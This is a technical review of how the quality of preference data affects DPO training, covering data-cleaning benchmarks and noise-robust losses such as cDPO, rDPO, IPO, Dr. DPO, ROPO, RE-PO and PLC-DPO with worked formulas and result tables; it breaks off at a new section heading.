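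One experiment varied the labeller by giving the scoring model six different sets of instructions, while keeping the prompts and the number of pairs fixed. Asking it to score one answer at a time worked best, with an average of 43.5 points over five benchmarks. The most elaborate instructions, which asked for a comparison with detailed guidelines and an explanation, gave 40.3, and the SFT model scored 34.0.

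They also compared two scoring models. One was a specialized reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench, which tests how often a model picks the better of two answers. The other was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a general language model that scored 84.0. Training on Llama's labels still gave results 1.4 points higher on average, so a labeller's accuracy on a standard test doesn't reliably predict how useful its labels are. However, the scores probably also determined which answers were paired, in which case the two data sets differed in their text as well as their labels.

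The effect of prompts is harder to isolate because changing a prompt also changes its answers. He et al. scored five models' answers to each prompt and selected prompts by how much the scores varied. Prompts with low variation gave the best results, but they also tend to have small gaps between winners and losers. Improving prompts directly has the same problem because, as *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out, a better prompt also raises the quality of the rejected answer, which narrows the gap. DPO learns little from pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin, so the narrower gap may itself contribute to the benefit of better prompts.

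The rejected answer is the easiest part of a preference pair to change on its own. In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) kept the prompt and the good answer, and created the rejected answer by having the model rewrite the good one with a deliberate mistake: a wrong fact or calculation, faulty logic, or invented information. They trained with KTO, which learns from good and bad answers without needing them in pairs. Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.0% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness and 46.8% on the MATH benchmark when trained with ordinary rejected answers, and 60.2% and 56.5% when trained with the rewritten ones.

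Those effects are large for a change in the losers alone, whereas *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the losers' quality had little influence. The training methods differ, which may explain part of the conflict. Also, a deliberate mistake changes what the loser gets wrong as well as how good it is. When the loser differs from the winner mainly in one error, the model can learn more precisely what to avoid. The benefit wasn't universal, as Llama3-8B became more truthful but did worse on mathematics and reasoning than with ordinary losers.

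Poor answers can also enter before preference training. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced Dr. DPO, Wu, Xie and colleagues distinguish "pointwise noise" (poor answers) from "pairwise noise" (swapped labels). To test pointwise noise on Anthropic HH, they included rejected answers in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data and left the preference pairs unchanged. The more poor examples they used, the lower the best value of β, as one would expect if a bad starting model needs more freedom to change. The experiment therefore measures recovery from a damaged SFT model, not the effect of poor answers in the preference pairs.

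Researchers can vary the score gap between the two responses in a pair by sorting scored pairs into separate training sets. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares three such sets of 5,000 pairs each. On SysBench, which tests how well models follow system instructions, the model met 80.9% of the constraints after training on pairs one point apart, 82.9% with a gap of two points and 83.2% with three or more. The paper attributes the improvement partly to more accurate labels, since a judge's occasional mistake is less likely to reverse a wide gap. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a wider gap from the effect of fewer labeling errors.

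| Property changed | How | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller | New scoring instructions or scoring model | Which answers form a pair |
| Prompt | Selection by quality or by spread of scores | Topic, answer quality, gap |
| Winner | Answers from a stronger or weaker model | Gap, length, similarity to the trained model's own answers |
| Loser | Deliberate mistakes in a good answer | Gap, type of error |
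| Gap | Selection by score difference | Share of wrong labels |

### Size, length and familiarity

Selecting better pairs usually leaves fewer of them, and the number of pairs matters by itself. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, drew random subsets of the same UltraFeedback data. Doubling the subset from 5,000 to 10,000 pairs raised DPO's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32.9 to 36.7, and its win rate on the Arena-Hard prompts from below 0.5% to 6.1%. Its score on a third benchmark, MixEval-Hard, fell by a point. They also trained the SFT model on each subset's best answers, so DPO's starting point changed slightly. Even so, anyone who compares 5,000 good pairs with 10,000 mixed ones needs a control group of 5,000 random pairs.

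Length is another common confound. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winners in comparisons of medical answers were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with safety-critical qualities. Selecting clearly preferred answers would therefore also select long ones. Such accidental differences matter because the trained model picks them up. *DCRM* (2025) classified the differences between winners and losers as relevant, such as helpfulness, or irrelevant, and found that training changed a model's answers in both ways, in proportions similar to those in the data.

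Answers also differ in how closely they resemble what the model being trained would write. He et al. got the best results by mixing the model's own answers with those of other models. Replacing poor winning answers with ones from a much larger model improves their quality but makes them less similar to the trained model's own.

### Can two weak answers teach anything?

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a pair of weak answers can improve a model even when both are worse than the model's own, because the model can learn from the difference between them.

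One experiment tested this by counting the bold section headings in each answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote 5.9 on average. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, because the model imitated them. DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to write more headings and went far beyond the number in the data. When the preference was reversed, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, it was 6.1, close to the original average.

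The Everest pair with two false answers could work similarly. Preferring "100 °C" to "130 °C" might teach the model to give a lower boiling point for the mountain than it otherwise would. But the pair doesn't show how much lower the answer should be, so the model could go below the correct 70 °C.

Geng and colleagues found a much smaller effect for general quality. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the preference reversed lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. A 0.4-point gain would be unconvincing alone, but the reversed control changed the score in the expected direction.

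A larger experiment by Geng and colleagues gives stronger support. They started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. This version averages 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's developers had built its preference data with much stronger models, including GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues replaced those preference pairs with answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as winners and a 1.5-billion-parameter one as losers, without judging individual pairs. GPT-4o's later judgments matched only 80.5% of the labels, so in the previous section's terms, the data set had weak answers and about 20% noisy labels. The model trained on it still averaged 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 of the original recipe.

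The quality of the winners mattered up to a point. Winners from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which is much weaker than the model in training, raised the average score by only 2.1 points. Once the winners were about as good as that model's own answers, improving them further added little. A wider quality gap between winner and loser helped until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Training on pairs of two very strong answers, one from a 72-billion-parameter model and the other from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model, left the model worse than if it had had no preference training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this training lowered the probability of both answers and so discouraged good behaviour.

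A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps reconcile these results with the evidence for good winners. If winners and losers are drawn independently for each prompt, the model that minimizes the DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

p₀ × (w/l)^(1/β)

where p₀ is its probability under the reference model, w its frequency among winners and l its frequency among losers. Suppose "70 °C" makes up only 2% of the winners and 1% of the losers. With β = 0.5, its weight still rises fourfold before rescaling. Two weak sources can therefore teach the right answer if the better source produces it relatively more often. If neither ever produces it, the formula gives no reason to favour it, and any improvement has to come from the network generalizing, as it did with the headings.

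A model should learn little from two equally weak answers, because they don't differ in quality. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tests this with 2,000 good pairs and 2,000 bad pairs from UltraFeedback, in which both answers have the same score. On AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 4.2% with the good pairs and 3.3% with the bad ones, while Llama-3-8B did slightly better with the bad pairs (2.9% against 2.7%). The paper reports a slight benefit from absolute quality, but results this low and inconsistent show little more than that quality has a weak effect when both answers in a pair score the same.

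He and colleagues, by contrast, recommend high absolute scores and a moderate gap of two or three points, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports that better answers produce better models when the gap is held constant. So answer quality still matters, but a cleaning method can do harm by discarding every pair of mediocre answers, because some of those pairs contain a useful difference.

### How PrefCleanBench compares cleaning methods

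Yeh and Li tested 13 cleaning methods on four public data sets. Anthropic HH has 160,800 training pairs and UltraFeedback has 54,825. PKU-SafeRLHF, which consists of answers to harmful prompts, has 72,996. HelpSteer2, with human ratings of general assistance, has only 8,677. In the main experiment, they trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of each data set.

The 13 methods combine a way of finding suspicious pairs with a treatment, either removing the pairs or flipping their labels:

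- **GPT-4o judge:** GPT-4o scores both answers and flags the pair if the loser scores higher.
- **Reward gap:** eight models trained on the data set itself score the answers, and the method flags the 10 to 40% of pairs where the winner's average lead is smallest or most negative.
- **Reward-model vote:** six public reward models vote on each label. One version flags a pair if all six reject the label, the other if more than half do.
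- **Prompt selection:** a tagging model describes each prompt, and the method keeps the 6,000 most complex or most diverse prompts.
- **Instruction-following difficulty (IFD):** a language model measures how much the prompt helps it predict the answer. One version looks at the winner only, the other at the difference between winner and loser.

Yeh and Li used GPT-4o to compare 200 answers from each model trained on cleaned data with answers from the model trained on the original data. The win-tie rate is the percentage of those 200 answers that GPT-4o judged better or equally good. The average reward is the mean score that a separate reward model gave the answers. Each cell below shows the win-tie rate, then the average reward.

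| Method | Anthropic HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | – / 6.00 | – / 4.11 | – / 6.32 | – / 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 49.0 / 6.11 | 67.5 / 4.19 | 73.0 / 6.93 | 47.0 / 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 57.0 / 5.77 | 58.5 / 3.99 | 62.5 / 5.75 | 51.5 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 68.0 / 6.33 | 68.0 / 3.89 | 66.5 / 6.48 | 63.5 / 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 52.0 / 5.25 | 69.0 / 4.11 | 64.5 / 6.13 | 46.5 / 5.21 |
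| Unanimous vote, remove | 61.5 / 6.28 | 63.0 / 4.05 | 52.5 / 3.27 | 52.0 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 62.5 / 6.84 | 63.0 / 4.02 | 55.5 / 3.20 | 42.0 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 70.5 / 7.29 | 65.0 / 4.25 | 77.0 / 8.48 | 75.0 / 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 69.5 / 7.01 | 63.5 / 4.03 | 55.0 / 3.18 | 49.5 / 5.46 |
| Complex prompts | 76.0 / 6.72 | 63.5 / 4.00 | 78.0 / 7.03 | 55.0 / 6.52 |
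| Diverse prompts | 69.5 / 6.77 | 63.5 / 3.91 | 71.0 / 7.17 | 62.5 / 6.68 |
| IFD of winner, remove | 38.5 / 3.97 | 58.0 / 3.84 | 67.5 / 6.24 | 53.0 / 5.83 |
| IFD gap, remove | 73.0 / 5.82 | 69.0 / 3.99 | 77.0 / 7.11 | 65.0 / 6.75 |
| IFD gap, flip | 56.5 / 5.33 | 65.0 / 4.07 | 66.0 / 5.23 | 47.5 / 5.50 |

Removing the pairs that a majority of reward models rejected gave the highest average reward on all four data sets. It raised the average reward in 30 of 32 comparisons across eight training methods, including DPO, and in 15 of 20 comparisons across five base models. The five base-model comparisons in which it did not raise the reward were all on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, so the benefit is better established for Anthropic HH and PKU-SafeRLHF.

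Yeh and Li attribute the success of voting to pairs in which both answers are harmful. They argue that GPT-4o keeps about half of these pairs because it has to pick one answer, while the six reward models split their votes, which makes the pairs more likely to be removed. This doesn't fit their majority-vote rule. If each model voted at random, at least four of the six would reject the label only 34% of the time, so voting would remove fewer of these pairs than GPT-4o does. The advantage of using several judges more likely comes from something else, such as averaging out their individual mistakes.

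#### Removal or flipping

Five of the methods for finding suspicious pairs come in both versions, which gives 20 direct comparisons across the four data sets. Removal had the higher average reward in 16 of them and the higher win-tie rate in 14, with one tie.

Bad prompts and answers are one reason not to flip flagged labels. Another is that flipping improves the labels only if more than half of the flagged ones are wrong. If 25% of all labels are wrong and a method flags 40% of the pairs, at most 62.5% of the flagged labels can be wrong, even if the method catches every error. With a realistic detector, that share could easily fall below half, and flipping would then add more errors than it corrected.

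A unanimous vote should flag fewer pairs with more certainty, which makes flipping safer. On Anthropic HH, flipping the unanimously rejected labels gave a reward of 6.84, compared with 6.28 for removing the pairs. Flipping also did better than removal on HelpSteer2, but both were worse than no cleaning.

#### Where the two scores disagree

In 25 of the 52 cells for cleaned data, cleaning improved only one of the two scores, average reward or win-tie rate, counting a win-tie rate above 50% as an improvement. In 24 of them, the win-tie rate is above 50% but the average reward fell. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods have a win-tie rate above 50%, but only three raised the reward, one of them by just 0.005. The scores conflict most for CPO, another preference-training method. With majority-vote removal on HelpSteer2, CPO had a win-tie rate of 70.5%, but its average reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

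Ties explain some of this because they count in favour of the cleaned data. Two equally good models would therefore score above 50%, and a rate of 58% may not be an improvement. The scores also come from judges with different standards. GPT-4o is instructed to consider helpfulness, harmlessness and level of detail, among other qualities, and the reward model may weigh these differently. Yeh and Li repeated the ratings with two more reward models. Majority-vote removal came first in six of eight comparisons, but one of the added models rated the uncleaned UltraFeedback above all 13 cleaned versions.

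GPT-4o cleaned the data for one method and judged the win-tie rates of all the methods, using the same instructions for both tasks. Any advantage this gave that method must have been small, because removing the pairs that GPT-4o rejected led to win-tie rates below 50% on Anthropic HH and HelpSteer2.

#### Removal ratios chosen by results

The reward-gap and two IFD-gap methods, and the IFD method based only on winners, need a removal or flipping ratio. Yeh and Li tried 10, 20, 30 and 40% and reported the best-performing ratio, so each of these methods had four attempts, compared with one for majority voting. With 200 prompts, a win-tie rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. If all four ratios were equally good, the best of four independent results would exceed the true value by about three points on average, by chance.

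The rule for choosing the best ratio also seems to vary. For reward-gap removal on UltraFeedback, the reported ratio of 20% had the highest win-tie rate but not the highest reward. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reported ratio of 20% had the highest reward, but 40% had a better win-tie rate (70.5% against 66.5%).

Yeh and Li conclude that removing 20 to 30% works best and note that this matches the estimated noise in Anthropic HH. Their results support this only weakly. For the two removal methods they tested at every ratio, average reward peaked at 10% in four of eight cases.

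#### What else could explain the gains

Prompt selection had the highest win-tie rate on Anthropic HH, even though it kept only about 6,000 of 160,800 pairs and didn't use the labels. Label correction therefore can't explain the result. Better prompts might explain it, but so might the shorter training that comes with a smaller data set. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on 6,000 random pairs, which would separate these two explanations.

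The PKU-SafeRLHF results are stranger. Removing only the pairs that all six reward models reject cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair that a majority rejects, which includes those same pairs, raised it to 8.48. A gradual reduction in label errors shouldn't produce this pattern. Some runs may have settled into a different style of answering harmful prompts, and repeating them with other seeds would show whether the cleaning caused the change. Yeh and Li don't report how much results vary between seeds, so small differences in the table deserve little weight. Majority-vote removal worked repeatedly across several models and training methods, which is stronger evidence than any single result in the table.

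### Comparing whole data sets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five public data sets that a developer might use. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, they trained the same SFT models on each data set with DPO and kept the training settings constant. TuluDPO and ORPO are general collections (ORPO is also the name of a training method), UltraFeedback and HelpSteer focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming tasks. The table gives the average over 14 benchmarks for two models, followed by three of the Llama model's individual scores.

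| Preference data | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen-2.5-7B, average | MATH | HumanEval (programming) | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 12.1 | 57.9 | 55.0 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 22.7 | 67.2 | 57.9 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 58.5 | 20.4 | 64.6 | 56.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 18.8 | 61.6 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 14.9 | 59.2 | 54.5 |
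| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 15.1 | 70.7 | 45.1 |

TuluDPO had the highest average for both models, but the ranking depends heavily on which topics the benchmark tests. The programming data gave the Llama model its best programming score and lowered its science score by ten points, so a benchmark with more programming tasks would have ranked the data sets differently. The data sets also differ in size, and Djuhera and colleagues name HelpSteer's small size as one reason for its weak results.

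They also had language models rate every prompt and a reward model rate every answer. At least three quarters of the prompts were rated good or excellent in every data set except HelpSteer, where 35% were rated average or worse. The reward model disagreed with 20 to 30% of the labels in every set except the programming one. Older data sets had similar disagreement rates, although GPT-4 had scored the answers in some of them.

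Djuhera and colleagues then assembled UltraMix from the five data sets, keeping pairs with good prompts, useful topics and labels that the reward model supported. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and gave better results on key benchmarks. Filtering by prompt quality alone or by reward alone was not enough. This shows that developers can build a better data set from existing ones, but not how much of the gain came from removing wrong labels, because prompt quality and reward are strongly correlated, so filtering on one also shifts the other, and UltraMix also changes the balance of topics.

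## The training methods compared and the errors each assumes

A developer can clean the data before training, or leave the data unchanged and modify the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Each modified loss assumes something about how many labels are wrong, whether the errors are random, or how to recognize a wrong label during training. When the assumption is false, the correction can do more harm than the errors.

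### Why flipped labels harm DPO

DPO updates a model more strongly the more its ranking of two responses conflicts with the label. The update's weight, σ(−margin), rises from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.95 at a margin of −3, whether the model's ranking or the label is wrong.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, worked out what DPO learns from unlimited data. Suppose an honest labeller prefers answer A with probability P, and a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. The formula for adding flips to native noise then also gives the probability that A appears as the winner:

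P(1 − ε) + (1 − P)ε = P + (1 − 2P)ε

DPO fits the labels in the data set, so when some are flipped, it learns the noisy preference probability instead of the true one, P. With 20% flips, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.74, and the reward margin that minimizes the loss falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Strong preferences shrink the most, while a weak preference of 0.60 falls only to 0.56.

Flipped labels weaken the preferences that the model learns from many similar pairs, and they also give it individual wrong labels to memorize. The memorization problem arises because most training sets have only one label per pair. If the network can fit each pair separately, DPO keeps raising the margin without limit, whether the label is right or wrong, because the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. Some losses help with only one of these problems.

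### Correcting for a known flip rate

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as slightly uncertain. Let L₊ be the DPO loss with the label as given and L₋ the loss with the winner and loser swapped. The cDPO loss is a weighted average of the two:

cDPO loss = (1 − ε)L₊ + εL₋

This is a form of label smoothing, a common technique against overconfidence. With one label and ε = 20%, the target probability is 0.80 instead of 1, so the margin stops growing at 1.39, and updates reduce it if it goes higher.

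Smoothing limits memorization but doesn't restore the weakened preferences. It applies the mixing formula a second time, so the observed 0.74 becomes 0.64, further from the true 0.90. As Liang and colleagues point out, flips leave cDPO's solution unchanged only if ε is set to 50%, but the two terms then have equal weight and the model learns no preference.

Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the sign of the second term and rescaled the result to get robust DPO (rDPO):

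rDPO loss = [(1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋] / (1 − 2ε)

On average over the random flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. To see why, let a be the DPO loss for the correct label and b the loss for the reversed one. The label is correct with probability 1 − ε, in which case the rDPO loss is [(1 − ε)a − εb]/(1 − 2ε). With probability ε it is reversed, and a and b trade places. The average is:

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)a − εb] + ε[(1 − ε)b − εa]} / (1 − 2ε)

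The two terms with b cancel. The coefficients of a add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so the average is a.

For example, the Everest pair with a margin of 0.90 had a DPO loss of 0.34 with the correct label and 1.24 with the reversed one. At ε = 20%, the corresponding rDPO losses are 0.04 and 1.54. Their average, weighted 80% and 20%, is 0.34, the same as the DPO loss with the correct label. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the DPO loss, so the correction also works for other losses, including those used to train separate reward models.

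#### What the correction costs

The correction removes the bias but makes the loss more variable, so the average is accurate only over many pairs. For a pair with a margin of 3, random flips give the rDPO loss a standard deviation of 2.0 at a flip rate of 20% and 7.3 at 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues turned this into a bound on how far the trained model's expected reward can fall short of the best possible model's. With n pairs and d trainable parameters, the main term is proportional to:

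1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

Dividing by 1 − 2ε, the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones, restores the signal to full strength but also amplifies sampling noise. When 40% of labels are flipped, 1 − 2ε is 0.2, so the bound is five times larger than with clean labels. Because the bound is proportional to 1/√n, bringing it back to its clean-label value takes 25 times as many pairs. With 20% flipped, it takes 2.8 times as many.

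These figures describe a guarantee, and actual losses may be smaller. The guarantee assumes random flips at a known rate, an SFT model whose answers cover the relevant possibilities, and a simplified language model in which only the last layer is trained. For a full neural network, the bound on parameter error includes a term that doesn't disappear with more data.

The rDPO update is also stronger than DPO's on every pair. Its weight is σ(−margin) + ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. The second term adds 0.33 at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%. This helps on average because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, but it also strengthens the wrong update on each flipped pair. The added term doesn't shrink as the margin grows, so with a single label per pair, rDPO encourages memorization even more than DPO does.

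#### If the flip rate is wrong

If a share q of the labels favours answer A, rDPO trains the model towards a preference of (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). In the earlier example, q is 0.74, and the correct ε of 20% recovers 0.90. Assuming 10% gives 0.80, which is still better than DPO. Assuming 30% gives 1.10, which cannot be a probability, so the margin grows without limit. Overestimating ε is therefore riskier than underestimating it.

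Honest disagreement causes the same problem. If 18% of honest votes go against the better Everest answer and a developer attributes them to a 20% flip rate, the target probability becomes 1.03.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate is known. For practical use, they suggest choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on held-out pairs. This check can't reveal systematic errors that the held-out labels share with the training labels.

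The steep fall of rDPO in Cho and colleagues' noise test may belong to a method other than this loss. They cite Chowdhury and colleagues when they discuss robust losses, but for the rDPO baseline they cite a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on separating length from quality.

### A fixed target for the margin

IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with the squared distance from a fixed target:

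IPO loss = (margin − 1/2)²

IPO's margin includes β, so at β = 0.1 the target is a difference of 5 between the two log-probability ratios. Once a pair reaches the target, its label no longer increases the margin. IPO doesn't rely on the Bradley-Terry model and has no term for flipped labels. It protects against them by limiting how much a single label can eventually change the model.

The table gives the margin that minimizes each of the four losses for a pair with a true preference of 0.90. The flip rate is 20%, and cDPO and rDPO use the correct value of ε. With clean labels, the margin would be 2.20 for DPO and 0.40 for IPO.

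| Loss | Margin with unlimited labels | Margin with one label |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | No limit |
| cDPO | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| rDPO | 2.20 | No limit |
| IPO | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Only rDPO recovers the clean margin when each pair has unlimited labels, and only cDPO and IPO stop at a finite margin when each pair has one label. Real training falls between these two cases because a network learns partly from similar pairs and partly by memorizing individual ones.

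IPO has a weakness on pairs where the model's ranking strongly contradicts the label. Its update strength is proportional to the distance from the target margin, so its update is seven times as strong at a margin of −3 as at 0, while DPO's is less than twice as strong. The labels on these pairs may well be flipped, and they therefore have more influence under IPO than under DPO until the margin recovers.

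### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Other methods treat a high loss as a sign that the label may be wrong. Dr. DPO, by Wu and colleagues, changes how the losses of many pairs are combined:

Dr. DPO loss = −β′ log(average of σ(margin)^(1/β′))

When β′ is very large, Dr. DPO's loss is the ordinary DPO average. At smaller values, Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's DPO update by a weight proportional to σ(margin)^(1/β′), which is close to zero if the model strongly favours the labelled loser. In a batch of two pairs with margins of 3 and −3, DPO gives each pair half the weight. Dr. DPO gives the second pair 18% at β′ = 2, 5% at β′ = 1 and 0.2% at β′ = 0.5. At the start of training every margin is 0, so all pairs have equal weight.

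Dr. DPO is named after distributionally robust optimization, which normally prepares a model for the worst case by giving extra weight to the examples with the highest loss. Wu and colleagues also describe Dr. DPO as preparing for the worst case, but their formula gives extra weight to the pairs with the lowest loss, so it optimizes for a favourable case. This makes sense if high losses come from wrong labels, but if they come from difficult, correctly labelled pairs, Dr. DPO gives too little weight to the examples from which the model has most to learn.

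Dr. DPO doesn't need a flip rate, but it does require choosing β′. Wu and colleagues handle poor answers in the SFT data by lowering β, which does not correct flipped labels. They show that the best β is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance that the model may move from the reference model.

#### ROPO

Liang and colleagues combine a lower weight for doubtful pairs with filtering. ROPO multiplies each update by:

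4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−margin) × (1 + α σ(margin))

The constant α controls how strongly the loss discounts contradicted labels. Liang and colleagues use α = 14 in their main experiments, which gives a pair with a margin of −3 a weight of 0.39, compared with 0.95 for DPO. The next table gives the weights for the methods that treat each pair independently, with ε = 20% for cDPO and rDPO. A negative weight means the model is trained against the label. How the weight changes down each column matters more than its overall scale, which a different learning rate can offset.

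| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | IPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 7.00 | 0.39 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | −5.00 | 0.17 |

ROPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model has not yet clearly ordered. The weight never exceeds 1 and settles at about 0.25 for extremely negative margins, so a label that the model contradicts always has some influence.

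This weight comes from a loss that adds α times a second term, σ(−margin), to the DPO loss. The second term's values for a label and its reverse sum to 1. If its value for the correct label is r, random flips at rate ε change its expected value to (1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r), or ε + (1 − 2ε)r. The flips add a constant and shrink the rest, so the same model minimizes this term with or without them, and the method doesn't require an estimate of ε.

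However, the second term ignores how strong a preference is. On its own, it would push the model to complete certainty about any pair where one answer has a majority. Adding some DPO loss softens this, but not by much. At α = 14, a true preference of 0.90 becomes 0.99 with clean labels and 0.97 with 20% flips, so the flips make little difference. But a genuine 60–40 split becomes 88–12. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO loss partly because softer preferences could help avoid discrimination against minorities, and this example suggests that α = 14 leaves only limited protection.

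After a round of training, ROPO removes the pairs with the highest losses (20% of all pairs in the main experiments) and trains again. Liang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss is a poor basis for this filter. If 30% of the labels are flipped and honest labellers agree on only 60% of choices, the model's preference probabilities must already be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that a flipped pair has a higher DPO loss than a correct one. For the second term of the ROPO loss, being within 50 points is enough. In their test on TL;DR, flipped pairs made up about 34% of the fifth of pairs with the highest DPO loss and 60% of the fifth with the highest ROPO loss, so 40% of the pairs the ROPO filter discarded had not been flipped by the experimenters.

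ROPO partly replaces the pairs it discards. For each removed pair, the model writes several new answers, and ROPO pairs each one with each original answer and labels the original as the winner. It adds the new pair with the lowest loss to the training set. This assumes that the original answers are better than the model's own, which may not hold in mixed-quality data. If both original answers make false claims about Everest and the model's new answers are correct, every candidate pair is mislabeled.

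The loss does not need the flip rate as an input, but the filter requires setting the share of pairs to remove. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed share can remove too many or too few pairs when the noise level is unknown.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

#### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, estimate the probability that each label is correct. Their method, now known as RE-PO, gives every labeller a reliability R, the share of that person's labels that match a common preference. If p is the probability that the current model assigns to the labelled order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is correct:

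w = pR / [pR + (1 − p)(1 − R)]

For a pair with a margin of −3, p is 0.047. In that case, w is 0.17 if the labeller is right 80% of the time and 0.49 if the labeller is right 95% of the time. It is higher for the more reliable labeller because their disagreement with the model is better evidence that the model is wrong.

RE-PO then alternates between training the model and updating its estimate of each labeller's reliability. The training loss is w times the loss for the given label plus 1 − w times the loss for the reversed label. The update moves each labeller's estimated reliability towards the average w of their pairs. This is the expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard way to estimate hidden quantities. RE-PO works with DPO, IPO and other preference losses.

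The two parts of the loss add up to an update weight of w − p. When R is above one half, w is always larger than p, so the update still moves towards the given label even when that label is wrong, but much more weakly than in DPO. For the margin of −3 and a reliability of 80%, its weight is 0.12, compared with 0.95 for DPO. Cao and colleagues say instead that for a wrong label, the second part comes to dominate and reverses the direction of training.

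With a single fixed reliability of 1 − ε, RE-PO in effect fits the probability of the observed labels after random flips. Chowdhury and colleagues considered the same likelihood and rejected it because its average differs from the clean loss. However, the loss it gives is still minimized at the true preference. In the running example, 20% flips turn a true preference of 0.90 into an observed 0.74, so fitting the observed 0.74 recovers 0.90. RE-PO goes further by estimating the flip rate from the data, separately for each labeller.

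Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones, but only if the model's preference probabilities are already perfectly calibrated. In practice, the model and the reliability estimates both start out wrong and have to improve together. Labels alone also can't distinguish the right solution from one with the preferences and reliabilities both reversed, but starting each reliability estimate above one half makes the reversed solution less likely.

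The method also assumes a single collective preference. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people can legitimately disagree, but treat such disagreement as noise, so a careful labeller with minority views would receive a low reliability estimate. If a data set doesn't record who labelled each pair, all labellers have to share one estimate, and the method can't distinguish careful labellers from careless ones.

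#### PLC-DPO

Cho and colleagues allow for three possibilities: the label is right (clean), the label is reversed (flip), or neither answer is clearly better (tie). PLC-DPO first compares a pair's margin with the recent average:

z = (margin − running average) / running standard deviation

It then computes a score for each state:

clean: log π_clean + z/τ_dir

flip: log π_flip − z/τ_dir

tie: log π_tie − |z|/τ_tie

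Each π is a starting weight, and the two τ constants set how quickly the scores respond to z. PLC-DPO exponentiates the scores, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the results to weight three losses. The clean loss is ordinary DPO, the flip loss is DPO with the winner and loser swapped, and the tie loss, log(1 + e^|margin|), pulls the margin towards 0.

Since z is measured relative to the running average, a pair can look flipped even when its margin is positive, meaning the model favours the labelled winner. If the running average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a z of −1.5. With equal starting weights and both τ constants set to 1, the flip state then receives 91% of the weight. Some pairs are below average in any data set, including one with perfect labels.

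PLC-DPO's reversal is stronger on a pair with a small positive margin than on one whose label the model clearly rejects. If PLC-DPO assigned a pair entirely to the flip state, the update weight would be −0.62 at a margin of 0.5 and −0.05 at a margin of −3. DPO's weight at −3 is 0.95, so for strongly contradicted labels the main effect is to remove DPO's push toward the label rather than to teach the opposite preference.

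Cho and colleagues limit the damage from wrong assignments in several ways. PLC-DPO starts with ordinary DPO and later mixes in the corrected loss according to how clearly one state dominates. Over a full run, the corrected loss had an average weight of 0.29, with ordinary DPO making up the rest. Gradients don't flow through the state weights, so the model can't lower its loss simply by changing how it classifies a pair.

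### Weighting single tokens

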